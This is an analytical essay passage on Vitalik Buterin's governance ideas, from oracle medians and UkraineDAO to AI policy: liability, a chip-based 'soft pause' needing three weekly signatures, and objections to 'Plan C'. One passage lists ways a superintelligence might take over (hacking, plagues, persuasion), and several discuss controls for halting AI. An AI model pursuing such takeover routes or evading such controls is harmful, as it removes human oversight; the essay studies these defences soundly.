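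Buterin concludes that concave decisions benefit from many people's views, because averaging them removes the extremes. Convex decisions suffer when a group settles on a muddled compromise, so one person or a small team with a clear plan may do better. Returning to the distinction in January 2026, he recommended averages or medians for concave problems and accepted leaders for convex ones, with a decentralised process to keep the leaders in check.

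Whether a decision is concave depends on the problem, while a system's position on the bulldozer versus vetocracy axis depends on its procedure. A system can also involve many people in a decision without giving each of them a veto. If 100 people each name a tax rate and the government adopts the median, all of them have some influence and none can block the result. If all 100 must consent to any change, the old rate will probably stay, however bad it is.

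The two distinctions can still be combined, though the way suggested here is not Buterin's. A group can settle concave decisions by taking an average, without vetoes, and appoint somebody to make convex ones while keeping the power to replace that person. Vetoes are most useful for convex commitments where the existing rule is already one of the good extremes. Bitcoin's coin limit is probably one of these, because raising it by even 1% would show holders that somebody could raise it again.

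### A price feed that takes weeks to capture

*DAOs are not corporations* also describes a design that gives many people influence without letting any of them block the others. Many financial applications need a price from outside the blockchain, such as the dollar price of ether, and the system that supplies it is called an oracle. Someone who corrupts the oracle can make good loans look bad and seize the collateral.

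In Buterin's design, 13 providers each report a price and the application uses the median, the seventh-highest. A vote can replace one provider each week.

Suppose the true price is about $2,000 and the honest reports range from $1,990 to $2,010. Six corrupt providers who all report $1 can pull the median down only to $1,990, the lowest honest report. With a seventh, they can make it $1. An attacker who captures the vote can add only one provider a week, so users who notice the first bad appointment have at least six weeks before the seventh to withdraw their money and move to another oracle.

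Users have six weeks only if the other providers stay honest. If two of them already secretly work for the attacker, the attacker needs only five appointments and users have four weeks. The rule delays honest voters just as much. If all 13 providers were corrupt, voters would need to replace seven to regain control of the median. The design also protects only people who are paying attention and are able to leave.

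Buterin explained in his January 2026 posts why he was dissatisfied with existing oracles, many of which rely on votes by token holders. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) quotes him as saying that an attack on such an oracle can never cost more than all its tokens are worth. If an oracle protects $400 million, its tokens must be worth at least that much, or an attacker could profit by buying them all. If investors expect a 10% return, the tokens have to earn $40 million a year, so each year users pay a tenth of the amount protected. In practice an attacker might need only half the tokens, which would double what users pay.

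Buterin also complains that frequent votes wear people out. After a lively first month, people participate less and become less willing to stay informed. This is a problem for his own design, because a weekly vote that few people follow is easier to capture. He suggests that AI could reduce the number of decisions people face, as long as it supports human judgment rather than replacing it. He also suggests that cryptography could keep votes private so that governance doesn't become "a social game".

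### UkraineDAO's teams

A group can also reduce the number of decisions that everyone must make. UkraineDAO raised money to help Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Buterin admired its structure, in which a broad core could create teams and give them resources, but each team then worked largely independently under its own leaders.

Buterin connected this to his earlier distinction between concave and convex decisions. Funding is mostly concave, because giving a team a moderate sum is usually better than a coin flip between nothing and twice as much. Work inside a team is more convex, because its choices need to fit together. A broad core is slow, but its slowness matters less when it makes few decisions.

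Buterin acknowledged that such a group could turn into an ordinary corporate hierarchy. To avoid this, he wanted the core to draw on many different people, and the teams to face occasional checks on their competence and aims but not take orders. UkraineDAO provided limited evidence that this works, because by September 2022 its core had funded outside organisations but no teams of its own.

On the axis, each team is a bulldozer with a limited budget, though Buterin did not use those terms here. This arrangement works well if a bad project wastes only the team's own money, but less well if one team can damage the whole group's reputation. In that case the most overconfident team may be the one that acts, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

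### An Ethereum that can stop changing

In January 2026 Buterin wrote that Ethereum should reach a point where its developers could stop changing it and it would remain useful. He compared the applications he wants to a hammer, which still works if its maker goes out of business. An application can't be like that if its base layer needs constant updates, even if the updates come from an open process rather than a company. He didn't ask developers to stop yet, because Ethereum first needs more capacity and protection against quantum computers, among other things.

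The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network's development, adopted a similar aim in a mandate that March. According to Blockchain Commons, the mandate includes a "walkaway test" of whether Ethereum could continue without the foundation. This is stricter than a promise not to interfere, because a foundation that everyone depends on has power over the network even when it doesn't use it.

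Buterin also wants this robustness to extend beyond the base layer. In 2021 he suggested that applications should have more freedom to act than the blockchain beneath them. In his January posts on DAOs, he asks for dependable oracles and ways to settle disputes, so that the base layer's decentralisation "also applies to the world that gets built on top". This is a sensible refinement, because an oracle that hundreds of lending services rely on serves as a base layer for them.

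Buterin's examples are less demanding. In March he described Ethereum as one of several "sanctuary technologies", open tools that let people live and work together under outside pressure, and he counted the satellite internet service Starlink among them. Christopher Allen, writing for Blockchain Commons, objects that a single corporation owns Starlink, so its users have no protection if the owner changes its mind.

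## AI governance, 2022 to 2026: where Buterin wants action to be easy and where he wants it stopped

*What do I think about network states?* (2022), which Buterin published seven months after he proposed the axis, reviews a book by the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan. Srinivasan's "network states" are online communities that buy land around the world and eventually seek diplomatic recognition. One of his examples is a zone outside the jurisdiction of the FDA, America's drug regulator. Buterin likes the idea that some jurisdiction would allow almost any experiment. He worries more about paralysis and a creep towards authoritarian world government than about someone inventing a technology that "dooms us all". But he makes an exception for unfriendly AI, about which he describes himself as cautious.

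Neither "bulldozer" nor "vetocracy" appears in this essay or in Buterin's two main essays on AI, from 2023 and 2025. Placing the three essays on the axis is therefore an interpretation, though all of them discuss who should be able to act without permission.

Buterin makes the exception because he sees no way for people to defend themselves against a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He thinks they could protect themselves even from an engineered virus, with air filters, germicidal ultraviolet light, early detection and fast vaccines. Harmful inventions would be harder to stop in a world with a hundred lightly regulated laboratories, because a single reckless laboratory could produce one. So he doesn't want network states to have absolute sovereignty, and he wants countries to cooperate on bans where defence isn't enough.

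### The terminal patient

One reader of the 2021 essay drew a very different lesson about AI, arguing that anyone who expects inaction to end in extinction should want fewer vetoes, because more varied outcomes give humanity a better chance of surviving. For the same reason, a terminal cancer patient can reasonably try an experimental drug that might kill them.

A little algebra shows when this works. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the vetoes stay. Let *a* be the chance that removing them prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and *b* the chance that removing them causes one that wouldn't have. Removing the vetoes improves the odds of survival only if

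pa > (1 − p)b

If catastrophe is certain, the right-hand side is zero, so any chance of rescue is worth taking. At lower values of *p*, the answer depends on how *a* compares with *b*.

| Chance of catastrophe if vetoes stay (*p*) | Removing them helps only if *a* is more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times *b* |
| 10% | 9 times *b* |
| 50% | equal to *b* |
| 90% | one-ninth of *b* |

Buterin's main essay on AI, *My techno-optimism* (2023), cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers estimated, on average, a 5–10% chance that AI will kill everyone. Someone who accepts that estimate needs to be very confident that fewer vetoes would do more good than harm before supporting that change.

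A more basic problem with the cancer analogy is that a tumour grows if doctors do nothing, but a hostile superintelligence exists only if somebody builds one. Removing vetoes in general would free the people building it as well as the people trying to protect against it. The argument works much better for removing particular vetoes, such as slow vaccine approval, which is close to what Buterin later proposed.

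### Speeding up defence

*My techno-optimism* responds to a manifesto by Andreessen and to "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress in general. Buterin shares much of their enthusiasm. He thinks the FDA is far too willing to delay or block drugs and that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm. But he wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. He calls his programme d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

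The programme covers four kinds of defence:

- Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail.
- Biological defence includes clean indoor air and vaccines that local laboratories can make.
- Cyber defence includes secure operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact, such as their citizenship, without revealing who they are.
- Information defence includes Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

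Buterin thinks these technologies reduce the need for central control. If computers are more secure, for example, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch individual hackers. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months. In this scenario, filters already clean most indoor air, and about 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when a test indicates they should.

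A hypothetical example shows why the filters matter. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of people voluntarily take precautions and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. Without filters, the same effort only lowers the average to 1.2, so the outbreak keeps growing. Stopping it would then require more than two-thirds of people to take precautions, and a government might force them to.

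Buterin also had a practical reason for preferring defence to punishment. He had advised Gitcoin Grants, which distributes money to public projects according to how many people donate to them. When he proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding, many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups find it much harder to respond to harm than to reward good work, and that even democratic organisations often leave cases of harm to a central board. Good defences leave a group with fewer such cases to judge.

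*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) describes the programme as a preference on two scales: for technology that small groups can deploy over technology that needs large ones, and for defence over offence. The first scale resembles the bulldozer axis, because a school that buys an air filter doesn't need anyone else's consent. The second helps explain when such freedom is safe, though Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify. A tool that finds software flaws, for example, helps whoever uses it first, whether the owner or a thief.

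### OpenAI's board

Ten days before Buterin published the 2023 essay, OpenAI's non-profit board tried to fire the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board was supposed to restrain the company if the pursuit of profit became dangerous. Buterin thought this design was well-intentioned but called the result an "abject failure". Five people had made a major decision based on secret information and would not explain it. Employees then sided with Altman and threatened to quit en masse.

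The board had a formal veto over how Altman ran the company, but the company couldn't function without its employees, which gave them a veto over the board. Buterin objects mainly to the small number of people involved and their secrecy. If the board had explained its reasons, it might have kept enough support to enforce its decision, but it might also have given Altman more time to organise against it, so openness alone may not be enough.

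Buterin thought too many plans for AI gave a small group extreme power and relied on it to behave well. In nine online polls, he asked whether people would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI with a decade's head start or have everyone delayed by a decade. The group was a company, a government or an international body. A majority chose delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. The polls were small, and people who follow Buterin online are probably more suspicious of central power than most.

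Buterin also doubted the main alternative, in which many companies build AIs of roughly equal power. Ethereum had tried to keep any one program from dominating its network, and it took deliberate effort to reduce the share of the leading one, Prysm, from above 70% to below 45%. A superintelligence that could improve itself might pull too far ahead for anyone to restore the balance. He preferred AI that enhances human thinking, at first through tools that people guide step by step and later through brain–computer interfaces. He left open how to stop somebody from building a more independent superintelligence in the meantime.

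### Too late for air filters

Critics in the AI safety community focused on this gap. They argued that defensive technology might work given half a century, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence only three years after that. Accelerating defensive technology would therefore not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his essay and admitted that he had offered no specific strategy for slowing anything down.

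In the first part of his two-part reply in January 2025, Buterin matched d/acc's defences to the ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. This is more hopeful than his 2022 statement that no self-defence exists. But a superintelligence might find a route nobody had prepared for, and the defences still take time to build.

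Second, he considered which regulations he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be five years away. He was wary of rules that fit only current technology. A failed California bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thought a military was the most likely to build a catastrophic superintelligence, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

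Buterin's first choice was therefore liability, which lets people act without permission but makes them pay for the harm they cause. He favours putting much of it on users, because they decide what an AI does, but accepts that many couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He would also put some on companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of hacked equipment liable for what an AI does with it, which would give organisations such as hospitals and power companies a reason to improve their security.

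Liability works badly for the largest risks. Suppose a company with $50 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected bill is $500 million, or half a percent of the expected harm. If the damage is human extinction, nobody is left to sue. Compulsory insurance, which Buterin had suggested in 2022 as a substitute for licences, would make more money available to pay for damage. It would also bring back a kind of veto, because an insurer could stop a project by refusing to cover it.

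### Three signatures a week

If liability proved insufficient, Buterin would support a way to impose a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks that time could be extremely valuable because people would use it with the urgency of wartime.

In the most developed version, every new industrial-scale AI machine would contain a secure chip that stops it from running without three signatures a week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military affiliation. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signers couldn't turn off one country's machines while keeping another's on. Laptops and other consumer devices would need no signatures, which is one reason Buterin aims for less than a 100% cut.

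Any one of the three bodies can stop the machines by withholding its signature, while running them takes all three. If the machines ran by default and stopping them required all three signatures, any one body could keep them running.

| Rule | To keep computing | To stop computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines stop unless all three sign (Buterin's version) | All three must agree | One is enough |
| Machines run unless all three sign a stop order | One is enough | All three must agree |

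Both rules require three signatures, but they put the veto on different actions. Buterin's version makes it hard to run a large AI (vetocracy) and easy to halt them all (bulldozer). Whether a rule is vetocratic therefore depends on how many parties must agree and on what happens when they don't. Buterin's 2021 definition applies vetoes to disruptive actions, but people may disagree about whether building a superintelligence or turning off the world's data centres is more disruptive.

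His choice of default makes sense if a missed emergency would be far worse than a needless pause, but it could cause many needless pauses. If each body independently fails to sign in 1% of weeks, because of a dispute or a technical fault, the chance of at least one stop in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 79%. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is still about 14%. Backup procedures would help with technical faults but not with a body that refuses to sign until it gets something in return.

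Because the signatures cover every machine, a body can't use them to exempt a favoured military or company. But a country with few data centres loses little in a pause, so a body under its influence could readily threaten one. The lock itself also doesn't limit a pause to two years, since restarting the machines takes all three signatures. Bodies that wanted a firm limit would have to add one, perhaps by having the chips stop checking for signatures after a set time.

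### Could anyone build it?

Buterin says inspectors could verify the scheme with random checks, and he points to earlier proposals for registering AI hardware and verifying its location. Inspectors would have to confirm that the secure chips were present and that nobody had bypassed them. They would also have to find undeclared machines.

Older machines are a harder problem because they have no lock. Suppose the world's industrial AI computing power doubles every year, no old machines retire, and every new machine has the chip from a certain date. Half of the total would still be unlocked after one year, a quarter after two, and an eighth after three. A 90% cut would become possible only after about 3.3 years, and a 99% cut after 6.6. If a fifth of new machines lacked the chip, the cut could never exceed 80%. The soft pause is open to the same objection as air filters. If superintelligence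 is only a few years away, governments would need to start installing the locks well before most of them were convinced of the need.

Buterin describes both liability and the pause as stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. The pause is useful only if people spend the time building something more lasting.

Some AI companies now see a need for a similar option. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reprinted a statement backed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A lock that stops everyone at once would remove much of that worry, although countries would still have to trust one another enough to install it.

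They are still far from agreeing on using such an option. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is a problem for Buterin's plan too. One or two years might be enough to strengthen defences against a particular threat, but if Lifland is right, that is probably not enough time to learn how to make a superintelligence safe.

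### Data centres and platforms

In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres, citing AI's effects on jobs and children (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). Buterin replied the next day that it would be better to develop a pause button that could cut computing power by 90–99% if the risks became more acute. He was less hostile to limits than the headline of Basu (2025), *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI*, suggests. According to the article, he thought limits on very large facilities could slow AI more safely without holding back smaller projects.

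A moratorium prevents new construction but leaves existing machines running, so its effect builds gradually. If computing power would otherwise double each year, a two-year moratorium would leave the world with a quarter of what it would have had. A 90% pause would cut available computing power to a tenth of its current level within about a week. The moratorium needs no new kind of chip, however, so governments could impose it much sooner.

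Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later introduced a moratorium bill that would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without adequate safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, counts more than 100 local communities that have enacted their own moratoriums. These local vetoes may protect residents from noise or higher electricity bills, but they don't add up to a national pause, because a company refused by one town needs only one other town to agree.

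In "Balance of power", an essay about companies and governments that have become too powerful, Buterin still wants some actions to be easy. He supports forcing powerful organisations to let their technology spread, and he encourages people to build tools that connect to large platforms without permission. One such tool would be an independent app that lets people read a social network without the owner choosing the posts. Buterin wants to take a veto away from the platform here, whereas in 2021 he sympathised with developers whose work a platform could destroy by changing its interfaces. The positions are consistent because both aim to protect outsiders from the platform's owner. But forcing a technology to spread would be dangerous if it favours attackers, so the policy needs the same exception for hostile AI that he made in 2022.

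He has also kept objecting to AI that acts with little human involvement. In February 2026, after a developer announced an autonomous agent, Buterin criticised "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). Frequent human feedback adds a check at each step, but the user does the checking, so nobody needs a regulator's approval.

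### Against a safe bulldozer

Late in 2026, Buterin objected to "Plan C", a strategy Scott Alexander had written about in which safety-minded laboratories would gain a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his argument that a closed race of this kind could centralise decisions about AI and make even the safety-focused laboratories distrust one another.

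Plan C resembles one of the syntheses in Buterin's 2021 essay, in which someone bulldozes the status quo and vetoes then protect the result. With AI, whoever does the bulldozing might become too powerful for anyone to veto. The laboratories would also need to agree on which of them was safe enough to lead, and each has an obvious incentive to choose itself. Defenders of the plan could answer that somebody will probably lead anyway, and that a careful leader is better than a careless one. Buterin would have to show that his alternative can prevent a careless one from taking the lead.

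That alternative includes stronger defences across society, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He also wants wider access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and he suggests splitting the weights of some models. If several organisations each held a necessary piece of a model, any of them could stop it from running. Nobody has that power over an open-weight model, and no later agreement can recall the copies once its developer has released it.
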